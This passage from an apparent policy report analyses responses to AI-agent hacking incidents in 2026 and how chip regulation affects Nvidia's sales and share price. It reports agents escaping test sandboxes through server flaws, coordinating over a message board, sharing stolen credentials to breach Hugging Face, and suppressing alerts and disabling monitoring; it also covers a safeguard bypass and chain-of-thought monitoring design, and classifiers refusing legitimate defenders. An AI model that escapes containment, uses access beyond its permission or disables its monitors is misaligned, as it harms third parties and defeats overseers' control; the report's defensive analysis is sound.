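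A government could judge whether a pause was reducing the threat by running the same hacking test every three months on the best model attackers could download and the best they could rent, using the newest tools each time. If the scores kept rising, the pause would not be holding back hacking ability, even if inspectors had accounted for every chip.

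## Responses that leave chips alone

An agreement to slow AI development could take years to negotiate, and most chip controls would miss an attack that needs only one server. After an incident, a government or company can also contain and monitor AI agents better, restrict access to the models that hack best, fix vulnerable software faster, or use lawsuits and audits. The table compares these four responses.

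| Response | Time to take effect | In-house attack | Commercial-model attack | Self-hosted attack | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment and monitoring | Days to months | Yes | Only if the provider also monitors customers | No | Extra computing and interrupted research |
| Restricted access | Immediate for a new model | No | Yes, except through stolen accounts | Only if the weights stay private | Defenders who can't get help |
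| Faster repair | Days for one flaw, years for old systems | Partly | Partly | Partly | Engineers' time and faulty updates |
| Lawsuits and audits | Months to years | Yes | Yes, through the provider | Only if police find the attacker | Legal fees and staff time |

### Containment and monitoring at OpenAI

OpenAI could have noticed the problem well before its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 12 May, an agent in a training run left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file. By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in that server to reach the internet. Around the same time, six weeks before the agents got out again on 8 July, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and going online without permission.

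In August, OpenAI said it now requires agents doing high-risk work to run in virtual machines, simulated computers that separate them from the real one. Two independent layers of network controls surround them, so a flaw in one layer should not be enough to let an agent out. OpenAI was also isolating, restricting or replacing the shared services that agents can still reach, because agents had escaped through the package server.

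OpenAI also expanded its chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a second model checks an agent's written reasoning and actions as it works for signs of deception or attempts to get past security. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying, and the most serious alerts page them at any hour. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. This rule may matter more than the monitoring, because on 27 June staff knew that agents were misusing the package server and let the test continue.

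OpenAI believes the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is easier to catch an attack after studying it. In August OpenAI was still developing tools to stop every test of a given type at once and to end a test automatically if nobody answered the page.

Better instructions could also help at almost no cost. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI gave models the standing instructions and surrounding software from Codex, its coding product, and they attacked systems outside the test less than 1% as often as before. Testers can still measure how well a model hacks when they tell it to attack only the test's own systems.

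Two outside organisations, the evaluation group METR and the safety laboratory Redwood Research, investigated the agents' behaviour. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a study of legal powers to halt AI, summarises their findings. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to focus more on how the test's scoring program worked than on stealing the answers, so a monitor that looked only for stolen answers might have missed much of their activity.

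METR has also told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026). The weakness of that approach became clear in October, when OpenAI disclosed that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A developer should therefore run the monitor on machines the agents have no credentials for, and stop the work whenever the monitor stops reporting.

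Monitoring takes some compute, though not a prohibitive amount. A monitor with 10 billion active parameters, a tenth as many as the model in the illustrative attack, would read all of that attack's one billion tokens once. It would need

2 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP,

or 10% extra. False alarms could cost more, if each one interrupts an experiment that occupies thousands of chips.

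These measures are the most direct remedy for in-house attacks, and a developer can start them the same day, but they don't affect an attacker who runs an open-weight model privately. An outside tester could check whether they work by staging a harmless escape and timing how long staff take to stop it. In 2026, OpenAI stopped the test 23 days after the alert of 27 June.

### Keeping the best hacking models for vetted users

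Developers can also decide who gets to use a model's hacking abilities. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public, but classifiers (programs that sort requests by subject) sent anything about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards removed, and only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies could use it. They got access through a programme, run with the government, that had begun in April with about 50 organisations.

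This arrangement was disrupted within days. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and somebody demonstrated a way to bypass its safeguards. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Perez explains that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages and was fully restored by 1 July, after Anthropic trained a classifier to block the bypass.

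Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models could do similar things, and that nobody had shown any harm. The government published no specific security finding, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order prevented an attack. But it did also deprive the defenders in the vetted group of their best model.

Safeguards also block some defenders even when working as intended. Hugging Face had this problem in July, when commercial models refused to analyse its attacker's log. A small error rate can affect many honest users, because most people who ask about security flaws are not criminals. Suppose 1% of 10,000 security requests come from attackers, and a classifier blocks 95% of those and 5% of the rest. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 495 legitimate ones, about five times as many.

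Vetting reduces this problem for organisations that apply in advance, but a small company may not discover that it needs a less restricted model until someone breaks in. Providers could prepare an emergency procedure that confirms a victim's identity and opens temporary access within hours. Impostors would also have reason to use this procedure, so providers should limit the access to analysing the incident and monitor how the company uses it.

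Restricted access is most useful against attacks that use commercial models. It might have weakened exploit_agent, the attack program that Google found in November, by cutting off its access to some frontier models. But the program could switch between models, including local ones. Thieves who stole a vetted organisation's API key might get a version of the model with fewer safeguards, which makes those accounts especially valuable. Restrictions on a released model also don't cover an unreleased one that its developer tests without filters.

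### Repairing software before attackers use the flaws

Fixing flaws faster can work against all three kinds of attack, because an attacker can't exploit a fixed flaw, whether the attacking model runs at OpenAI, on a stolen account or on a private server.

Fixing flaws one at a time, after an agent has used them, is too slow when the agent can find another within days. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI staff blocked the flaws the agents had been using in the company's package server and reported one to JFrog, which makes the server's software. Two days later the agents began getting out through a different flaw that nobody had known about.

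Defenders can use AI to look for flaws before attackers do. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to search its research systems for flaws, and wants to move towards attacking those systems continuously. Software makers have an advantage because they can examine their code before anyone else sees it, but an attacker needs only one flaw that they missed.

Publishing a repair, or patch, creates a further problem, because a program such as exploit_agent can use it to find the flaw. Customers who have not yet installed the patch are then in more danger than before. Suppose half of the remaining customers install it every ten days. The share still exposed after a given number of days is

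0.5<sup>days ÷ 10</sup>.

If an attacker takes two weeks to turn a patch into an exploit, 38% of customers are still exposed when the exploit is ready, compared with 93% if an AI agent does it in one day. To bring that 93% down to 38%, half of the customers still without the patch would have to install it every 17 hours. These speeds are assumptions, but they show why writing patches faster is not enough if customers still take weeks to install them.

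Automatic updates would help many customers, but a faulty one could break thousands of machines at once. Software makers that run their programs as an online service can protect customers more easily, because they can install the repair everywhere before they publish the code.

Formal verification avoids part of this race. It uses a computer-checked mathematical proof to show that a program has a certain property, such as never reading memory it shouldn't, for every input the proof covers. Experts once needed years to verify even fairly small programs, and AI now makes this much quicker. But a proof covers only the properties someone thought to state, and most existing software has no such proof.

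Some break-ins don't depend on faulty code. On 10 July one of OpenAI's agents found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the other agents. Even a perfectly verified program would have accepted them, because they were valid. Searching public files for exposed keys and cancelling them takes much less work than proving software correct, and would have made the July attack harder.

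### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November 2026, four months after the break-in. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms the community at large. Both long predate AI agents. Bonta argues that OpenAI misled people about its safeguards and tested models it knew were dangerous in an environment it knew could fail.

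Boone reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. It pointed to the technical reports it had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The number is hard to interpret without a list of the incidents, which could range from a blocked network request to another incident like Hugging Face. Bonta accuses OpenAI of withholding the details and answering subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If the suit forces OpenAI to hand over the full list, it could help regulators decide how strict the rules for testing should be.

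The court may also have to decide who discovered the July attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. But OpenAI itself says an internal alert on 19 July led it to the break-in.

Lawsuits improve safety slowly, though the threat of one may make other developers more careful immediately. A judge could forbid OpenAI from running certain tests until it showed that it could contain them, without limiting how many chips it owns. But a suit needs a defendant, and Google named no group or state behind exploit_agent, so a similar case against its operator could not begin.

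### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers of oversight: controls on models during training and use, an internal team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent committee of the company's board.

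The companies also promised to ensure that their models do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This promise covers in-house attacks well, including during training. None of the four layers restricts chips, even though Nvidia signed. On the day of the signing, Trump repeated his support for building data centres quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

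The accord had no deadlines until the companies met officials on 3 December. Stan (2026) lists the agreed dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company has to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance |

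None of these deadlines is for finishing an audit, so a company could meet them all without an auditor having tested anything. The companies also choose the auditors and write the standards. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements, so a company that ignored it would mainly risk embarrassment. Amazon and Microsoft, two of the largest owners of AI compute, are not among the signatories.

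Still, the accord could bring outside auditors into six companies within months, whereas the FRONTIER Act, which would make audits compulsory, is only a bill. The audits would be more useful if the auditors could arrive unannounced, read the record of past alerts and publish how long each alert took to resolve.

### Who may order a halt

An auditor who finds AI agents breaking into another company needs someone with the power to stop them. Perez examined forty laws and other AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and only seven contained binding requirements about stopping AI. None of the forty fully specifies how to coordinate a halt, what evidence to preserve or when the system may restart.

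The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, but doesn't specify in enough detail who may use it and when. In the United States, state AI laws require reports and assessments but don't give officials the power to interrupt a running system, and neither does Executive Order 14409. A bill called the AI Kill Switch Act reached Congress in July.

Officials have improvised their responses. The June order against Anthropic was an export-control measure, but it restricted who could use two models and did not restrict chips. The Commerce Department never published the order or stated its legal basis. That month, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest. In July, nobody ordered OpenAI to stop its test.

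Perez also used two language models to classify about 1,400 incidents in which AI caused harm. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents that remained after screening, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, what was missing was mostly legal authority in cases of economic and informational harm, and mostly the technical means in cases involving AI agents. The language models may have misjudged some cases, but the finding on agents fits what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI had the right to stop its agents but had no tool for halting all such tests quickly.

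Perez therefore proposes a duty to keep agents stoppable wherever they run, and an emergency power to order a halt at the infrastructure level, including in data centres. The emergency power would be a compute control, but it would apply to particular machines for a limited time and would not require new chips. A regulator could order a cloud company to stop the servers running an attack and save their logs and memory for investigators, and a court would review the order within days.

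Such an order would work well against a single company's test. To use one against exploit_agent, the regulator would have to contact every provider whose keys appeared in the configuration file, preferably at the same time. Even then, the models on the attacker's own hardware would keep running.

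## How regulation changes the demand for chips

An emergency order that stops a few servers for a week would hardly affect chip sales, but an export ban, a building moratorium or a long pause in training could affect them a great deal. Chip companies often cite lost sales when they oppose such rules. Those claims are hard to judge without knowing how scarce chips are and who else would buy them.

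### Orders, sales and share prices

An order is a promise to buy, which the customer can postpone or cancel. In a shortage, some customers order more than they need in the hope of getting enough. A chipmaker records a sale only when it delivers the chips, so sales also depend on how much the factories can produce. A share price reflects what investors expect the company to earn over many years, so it can fall within minutes of a proposal that never becomes law.

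Orders can far exceed sales, as they did for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fit under earlier American export limits. Chinese companies reportedly ordered at least $16 billion worth in the first three months of 2025. In April the US began requiring a licence to export the chip to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, could not deliver another $2.5 billion and took a $4.5 billion charge, mostly for stock and supplies it could no longer use.

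The effect on chip demand also depends on whether a rule restricts training or inference. Nvidia now says AI is defined by inference, and its data-centre GPUs can be used for both training and inference. Suppose a developer owns 100 chips and uses half for training. If it has to stop training but customers are waiting for another 50 chips' worth of service, all 100 stay busy and it may keep ordering more. If customers want only ten more chips' worth, 40 chips sit idle and the developer has little reason to buy any for a while.

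### What a ban costs when chips are scarce

Suppose a maker can produce 100 chips a year. Customers in open markets want 95 and customers in a restricted market want 13. Without a ban, the maker sells all 100 and leaves eight orders unfilled. With a ban, it sells 95. The ban reduces sales by five rather than 13 because the maker could not have filled every order.

If open markets want 110, the maker sells 100 chips either way, and the ban only changes who gets them. The general rule is

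sales lost = min(capacity, open + restricted) − min(capacity, open),

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers.

| Capacity | Open markets want | Restricted market wants | Sales without a ban | Sales with a ban | Sales lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 95 | 13 | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| 100 | 110 | 13 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 120 | 110 | 13 | 120 | 110 | 10 |
| 120 | 95 | 13 | 108 | 95 | 13 |

The lost sales can also come later. Suppose open markets want 110 chips every year and the restricted market wants 13, customers wait if they have to, and the maker's capacity rises from 100 chips in the first year to 140 in the second. Without a ban, 23 orders carry over, so customers want 146 chips in the second year and the maker sells 140. With a ban, only ten orders carry over, and the maker sells 120. The ban therefore doesn't affect sales in the first year but reduces them by 20 in the second.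 The loss would be smaller if some customers gave up waiting, but larger in the long run if customers in the restricted market got used to a rival's chips.

A maker can also lose money without losing any sales. Take the case with 110 and 13 again, and suppose customers want those numbers at $40,000 per chip, with demand inversely proportional to price. The price that brings demand down to the 100 chips available is

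$40,000 × 123 ÷ 100 = $49,200 without the ban, and

$40,000 × 110 ÷ 100 = $44,000 with it.

The maker sells 100 chips in both cases but earns 11% less with the ban. Customers in open markets keep the difference, so an American cloud company may gain from a ban that hurts its supplier.

Nvidia doesn't seem to charge as much as it could, since customers are still queuing for its chips. Some of the scarcity raises second-hand prices instead. Huang said in May 2026 that GPUs Nvidia had sold four or five years earlier were rising in price (Milken Institute, 2026).

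The real market in late 2026 looks like the second row of the table. Nvidia said cloud GPUs had sold out as early as November 2025. In August 2026 its finance chief, Colette Kress, said customers' forecasts pointed to growth doubling in the next fiscal year but supply would allow only about 70%, according to FactSet's transcript, *NVIDIA Corp. (NVDA) Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026). Kress expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least January 2028.

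Kress presumably meant that revenue would double. If this year's revenue is 100, customers want 200 next year and Nvidia can supply 170. Regulation could then remove up to 30, or 15% of demand, before sales fell. This assumes that other customers would buy the same products at the same price. It also assumes that the forecasts are accurate, but customers who expect to get only part of an order have a reason to exaggerate.

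The chip shortage will eventually end. Nvidia's supply commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in one quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The new total is more than three times the quarter's revenue. A rule that costs Nvidia very little today could leave it with unsold stock in 2028, as the H20 licence requirement did in 2025.

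### Rules that lower demand

Regulation can close a market to a chipmaker. Nvidia's H20 revenue fell by $4 billion in the quarter after the H20 licence requirement, yet its data-centre revenue still grew, according to the *Q2 2026 NVIDIA Corp Earnings Call*. Data-centre revenue might have grown more without the requirement, so its growth doesn't show that the rule cost Nvidia nothing.

Nvidia's forecasts now depend much less on China. In the quarter to July 2026, H200 shipments to Chinese customers made up less than 1% of data-centre revenue, or under $890 million, and Nvidia assumed in its outlook that China would buy no data-centre computing products. A tighter limit on direct sales to China would therefore not lower that outlook. The November limit on renting chips to Chinese companies might lower it, because those chips are sold to data centres in other countries.

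A rule can also reduce training. The closest example is OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in, though it was voluntary and short. The pause doesn't seem to have reduced OpenAI's demand for chips. A month later, Kress put the company's existing and planned commitments at about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia computing.

A long pause could cut chip orders sharply. Chips last for years, so a company's orders depend mostly on how fast it is growing. Suppose a cloud company has 100 chips, replaces 20 a year and wants 50% more capacity. It buys 70. If a pause halves its growth to 25%, it buys 45. If growth stops, it buys only 20, a fall of 71%, even though it uses as many chips as before.

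Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, similarly predicts that if AI progress slows, the big cloud companies will stop building and rely on the data centres they have (Roytburg, 2026, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*). Suppliers would be hurt even if spending only stayed level. Kress expected the five largest cloud companies to raise their capital spending from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, so level spending would be about $500 billion less than suppliers are preparing for.

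Another analyst, Dan Ives, disagreed. He argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers would use the time to catch up, and China would keep going. That is a good argument against a slowdown by only two companies, but it doesn't apply to one that covers everybody.

Amodei has given a different reason to think that demand would hold up. Newtalk's *AI發展太快？* (2026) reports his view that even if the technology stopped improving now, companies might be getting only 5 to 10% of its potential value. This is a guess about value and doesn't measure chip demand, but if it is even roughly right, inference could eventually replace much of the demand lost from training. That probably wouldn't happen immediately, because cloud companies order chips for the customers they expect, and a pause would make them much less sure how many to expect.

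Limits on building data centres delay demand for chips. New York's moratorium is the main statewide example so far. Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, estimated that the company can earn about $40 billion per gigawatt of data centre with its newest systems, up from $18 billion two generations earlier. A one-year permit delay for a one-gigawatt data centre could therefore postpone up to $40 billion in sales if the developer cannot build elsewhere. While chips are scarce, however, Nvidia would probably ship them to another site.

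Limits on size may also push owners towards newer chips. At $40 billion per gigawatt, a data centre just under the 25-megawatt limit in four Ohio cities could still hold about $1 billion of Nvidia equipment. Kress claimed that the newest systems produce 30 times as much output per megawatt as the previous generation. If the gain is even close to that for ordinary work, an owner who can't get more land or power has a strong reason to replace old chips early.

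### Rules that raise demand

Buyers may stockpile before a deadline. Samsung's large shipment of memory to China in December 2024, just before US controls closed that market, looks like stockpiling. The rush for H20s in early 2025 was probably stockpiling too, at least in part, although Chinese companies also wanted chips to run DeepSeek's suddenly popular models.

Stockpiling mostly brings forward later sales. If a customer who needs ten chips a quarter buys 30 before a ban, the chipmaker has one very good quarter, then two with no sales to that customer. Stockpiling also weakens the rule, since the customer has nine months of supply. Short notice helps to prevent this. BIS gave three days' notice of its November rule, while Senator Cotton's version of the Chip Security Act would give exporters 180 days.

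A government can also require testing and monitoring, both of which use chips. Testing uses very few. An evaluation that repeated the illustrative attack 100 times would take between 14,000 and 110,000 chip-hours, or at most 13 chips running for a year. A thousand such evaluations a year would use at most about 13,000 chips. Monitoring uses more because it runs continuously. OpenAI's expanded monitoring of its agents is a documented example, and by the earlier estimate it might add about 10% to the compute of each job.

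National computing programmes are a much larger source of orders. Nvidia's business with them, mainly through regional cloud companies, more than tripled in the year to July 2026. In July it announced a partnership with Noetra, Japan's national AI company, to build a data centre for training open models. One reason for these programmes may be fear of losing access to American chips or cloud services. But Kress gave a simpler reason, that countries will offer a local company land and power they would never offer a large foreign cloud company, so it is hard to tell how much of this demand comes from regulation.

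### Rules that move demand

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia benefited by $180 million from selling some of its H20 stock outside China after the April 2025 licence requirement. H20 revenue fell by far more, $4 billion. A chip designed for one restricted market may not appeal to customers who can buy a better one. The simple example treats all chips as alike, so it understates the cost of a sudden ban.

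Customers can also switch to another chipmaker, and lifting a restriction doesn't necessarily bring them back. By July 2025 the US was issuing licences for the H20 again, but Kress told Nvidia investors that November that large orders had never arrived, because of geopolitics and growing competition in China (Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025)). By then Beijing was also discouraging purchases, so American policy only partly explains the missing orders.

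The November rule could move demand between data-centre owners in the same country. Since American companies can equip their own data centres in Malaysia without a licence, a Malaysian customer may rent from one of them instead of from a local operator waiting for approval. Nvidia's worldwide sales might not change, but the Malaysian operator would lose business.

### Huang's case against new rules

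By mid-September 2026, AI laboratories were asking for restraint, while the company that sells them chips was arguing against it. In *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs*, Hsiao (2026) called this split a political problem for US lawmakers. Huang made several different arguments within about two weeks.

On 10 September, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang suggested at a Goldman Sachs conference that the alarm over hacking was partly a sales pitch. He said the industry was preparing to launch security products, "and what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). On 14 September, according to Yicai (2026, *“AI减速论”砸向芯片股*), he praised the courage of an Anthropic researcher who had resigned over safety, but said the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety. The next day, he told Salesforce's Dreamforce conference, "We don’t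 need any new laws. We don’t need new regulations" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“We don’t need any new laws,” Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*).

Huang proposes that companies police themselves instead. He told the same audience that a company should run as fast as it can, pause if it feels out of control, and not ship a product it lacks confidence in (Long, *黄仁勋连番发声*). On 18 September, CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls for AI to be developed* reported that he thinks development should go "as fast as we can". *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%* (Dina, 2026) contrasted his talk of pacing with his new claim that there was no risk of AI ending the world by 2030.

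Huang is right that safety and speed don't always conflict. Repairing software faster, for example, makes it safer without slowing anyone's research. But his advice not to ship an unsafe product would not have prevented the July break-in, because OpenAI had not shipped the model that did most of it. A pause triggered by a feeling of being out of control would not have helped much either, since OpenAI didn't know its agents were inside Hugging Face.

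The sales-pitch argument is weaker still, because the break-in happened, the victim confirmed it and OpenAI stopped its own test. Security companies and AI laboratories do profit from fear of hacking, and a cautious buyer should discount their forecasts. Huang's argument is also hard to reconcile with his other prediction at the Goldman Sachs conference, that cybersecurity will probably be AI's next major use. That market will be large only if the threat is real or customers keep believing it is.

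Nvidia had invested nearly $50 billion in frontier laboratories by August 2026, and it expected about a quarter of its business the following year to come from laboratories that rely on its financial support. Long adds that Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion of financing for OpenAI's data-centre campus in Ohio. A pause that made it harder for OpenAI to earn money could therefore reduce Nvidia's sales and the value of its investments, and possibly require it to make payments under its guarantees.

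Erik Gordon, a business professor at the University of Michigan, told Bomey that Huang was "talking his own book" but also seemed to be a genuine optimist. The laboratories have interests too, since a slowdown could help whichever of them is ahead, and both OpenAI and Anthropic offer models for finding security flaws. These interests are a reason to give more weight to incident records than to either side's speeches, though they don't show who is right.

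### Whether hacking sells chips

Attacks themselves create almost no demand for chips. By the earlier estimate, 10,000 attacks a year would occupy at most about 1,300 chips. At $40,000 each, these would cost $52 million, or about 0.05% of the $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to October 2026.

Defence could create much more demand for chips. *Cybersecurity Is AI's Next Big Bet After Coding*, in the Free Press Journal, summarises Huang's reasoning that AI systems able to write software can also find flaws in it. Kwon (2026), in *젠슨 황 엔비디아 CEO*, adds that defenders would need computing power all the time because they have to watch their systems continuously. Nvidia already works with the security companies CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palantir. In September it announced that it was buying Hugging Face for about $13 billion.

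A rough estimate gives an idea of the scale. Suppose 100,000 organisations each use an AI model with 10 billion active parameters to read a billion tokens of security logs every day. That takes

2 × 10<sup>10</sup> × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>5</sup> = 2 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP a day.

The defenders would need between about 58,000 and 460,000 chips to do this, if each chip achieved between 5% and 40% of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The chips would cost between $2.3 billion and $18.5 billion, which is at most about a sixth of one quarter's data-centre revenue. With a model ten times as large, the defenders would need up to 4.6 million chips, or 23% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in the world.

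Huang's prediction is therefore plausible if many organisations run large models all day, but not if they run small ones and use a large model only for suspicious events. The second arrangement is cheaper and seems more likely for most of them. Some of the best defences, such as installing patches and cancelling exposed keys, need no AI chips. While Nvidia is selling everything it can make, new demand from defenders would raise prices or lengthen waiting times before it raised the number of chips sold.

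### Lobbying on chip bills

Companies' positions on bills fit the economics fairly well. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate added to its version of the annual defence bill in October 2025, would have made chip companies offer AI chips to American buyers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia opposed it. Microsoft and reportedly Amazon, which buy enormous numbers of chips, supported it. Congress left it out of the final defence bill that December.

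In a shortage, that bill would mainly have determined which customers got chips. Nvidia still had reasons to oppose it, including that extra bidders push up prices and that it risked losing Chinese customers before supply caught up. The cloud companies stood to gain for the same reasons. The Semiconductor Industry Association's opposition to the Chip Security Act in March 2026 is harder to explain by lost sales, because honest customers could still buy chips under location checks. Cost, delay and fear of further controls are more likely motives.

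Federal lobbying disclosures are a useful but limited check on such accounts. American companies that employ lobbyists have to report every quarter how much they spent, which bills and issues they lobbied on, and which chambers and agencies they contacted. They don't have to report which side they took or how much they spent on each bill, so a large total from Nvidia could reflect tax or trade policy as much as AI safety. Checking when a bill number first appears in the filings, and whether the bill's text changes afterwards, is more informative.

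Some influence is also more personal than lobbying. President Trump phoned Huang during a public event on 14 September and attacked any attempt to slow AI research or data-centre construction. Huang agreed and, according to Long, told him that such a slowdown would not be allowed to happen.

### Where safety and sales conflict

Most remedies aimed directly at hacking leave chip demand unchanged or raise it slightly. Containing agents during tests, keeping logs for longer and checking cloud customers all cost money, but none limits the number of chips an honest company can buy. Location checks might increase exports. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) describes an interview in which even Huang supported outside auditors.

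Export controls reduce chip sales less than the industry suggests while chips are scarce, but the loss grows once supply catches up. A government that receives a company's estimate of lost sales should ask how many chips the estimate covers, in which year, and whether someone else would have bought them. An estimate that counts every order from the banned market as a lost sale is too high if the maker could not have filled all of those orders.

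A rule meant to stop the world's training compute from growing unavoidably conflicts with chip makers' interests. They earn most of their revenue from that growth, and a long pause would remove much of that revenue even if every existing chip stayed in full use. Switching factories to inference-only chips would preserve some manufacturing work, but Nvidia would lose its most profitable products and might lose customers to start-ups.

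A government could reduce the harm to chip makers by announcing a pause years ahead, which would give them time to cut their supply commitments. But the announcement would give every developer a reason to stockpile training chips before the pause began, and inspectors would then have to find the stockpiles.

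## What hardware markets have done when regulation loomed

Share prices give an early sign of who investors expect to lose money from a new rule, and sales figures show what customers bought. Both are easy to misread, because chip companies' shares move a lot for other reasons and their sales have been growing fast anyway.

### How an event study works

An event study estimates how much of a share's price change came from a particular piece of news. Researchers first measure how the share usually moves with the whole market, for example over the previous 250 trading days. The result is a number called beta. If a share has a beta of 1.7, it usually falls by about 1.7% when the market falls by 1%. The abnormal return is the part of the price change that this relation does not explain:

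abnormal return = share's return − (beta × market's return).

The full formula also subtracts the share's average daily drift, which is too small to matter over one day.

The first trading day after Dario Amodei and other laboratory leaders called for slower AI development was Monday, 14 September 2026. Nvidia's shares fell 3.36% that day, which took $176.6 billion off the company's value, and the Nasdaq index fell 0.56%, according to Yicai. With an assumed beta of 1.7, the abnormal return is

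−3.36 − (1.7 × −0.56) ≈ −2.4 percentage points.

Nvidia had been worth about $5.26 trillion, so the abnormal loss was about $127 billion, slightly more than the $125 billion profit Nvidia reported for the six months to October. The exact beta makes little difference, since a beta of 1.3 would give $138 billion and a beta of 2.1 would give $115 billion.

The choice of index is a bigger problem. Nvidia and other AI companies make up much of the Nasdaq, so the calls for a slowdown probably caused part of the index's fall too. Subtracting that part understates the effect on Nvidia. If the calls caused the index's whole fall, their effect on Nvidia would be the full $176.6 billion.

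Nvidia's shares also move a lot on ordinary days. If the standard deviation of its daily abnormal returns is 2 percentage points, which is another assumption, a move of at least 2.4 points up or down would happen on nearly one trading day in four. Nvidia's fall on 14 September is therefore weak evidence on its own.

The size of the fall also doesn't show what investors expected to happen. If they thought a binding pause would halve Nvidia's value, a 2.4% fall would mean they now considered a pause about five percentage points more likely. If they thought it would cut Nvidia's value by a quarter, the same fall would mean about ten points.

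### Who lost and who gained

The other shares are more informative. The table gives closing prices for the suppliers (from Yicai) and Monday morning prices for the four large chip buyers (from Roytburg).

| Company | Role in AI computing | Change on 14 September |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Designs AI chips | −3.36% |
| AMD | Designs AI chips | −4.4% |
| Broadcom | Helps other companies design AI chips | −4.77% |
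| Micron | Makes memory | −5.25% |
| ASML | Makes lithography machines | −7.25% |
| Alphabet | Buys and designs chips, develops models | Almost +2% |
| Microsoft | Buys chips and rents them out | +1.6% |
| Meta | Buys chips, develops models | About +1.4% |
| Amazon | Buys chips and rents them out | About −1.6% |

The gains at Alphabet and Meta probably lasted until the close. Both belong to the communication services sector, which finished the day up 2.79%, while technology fell 1.67%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). Cybersecurity shares reportedly also rose.

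Shares in suppliers outside the United States also fell. SK Hynix lost more than 6% and Samsung 4%, and there were also losses for Siemens Energy and Schneider Electric, which sell electrical equipment to data centres (凤凰网's *美科技领袖呼吁放缓AI开发，全球AI股普跌* (2026)). TSMC fell only 1.2%, according to The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026). That may be because most of its advanced wafers go into phones and computers, although Samsung also depends on phones and fell much further.

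Investors seem to have expected a slowdown to hurt suppliers but save some of their customers money. Emmanuel Cau, a strategist at Barclays, told Yicai that people were asking whether companies would cut capital spending for the sake of safety. A chip buyer can benefit from such a cut, at least for a while, because it keeps earning money from its existing data centres. This explanation does not fit Amazon's fall, but it does fit the other three large buyers.

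There was other bad news that day. Oil was above $105 a barrel, the yield on 30-year US government bonds reached 5.38%, and traders saw an 88% chance of an interest rate rise that Wednesday. These pressures could explain a fall in the whole market, but they don't easily explain why Micron fell while Alphabet rose. The difference between suppliers and buyers is therefore better evidence than Nvidia's fall alone. But it covers only one day, and the suppliers' shares tend to move together, so the falls of five suppliers are not five independent observations.

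Investors also had reason to doubt that a slowdown would happen. Gil Luria, the analyst who expected a slowdown to hurt suppliers most, pointed out that no laboratory had announced a moratorium on training. President Trump called the concerns a hoax. The shares might fall much further if governments imposed a binding limit.

### The weeks before and after

Looking only at 14 September also hides how much Nvidia's value was already changing.

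| Date in 2026 | What had just happened | Nvidia's value |
|---|---|---|
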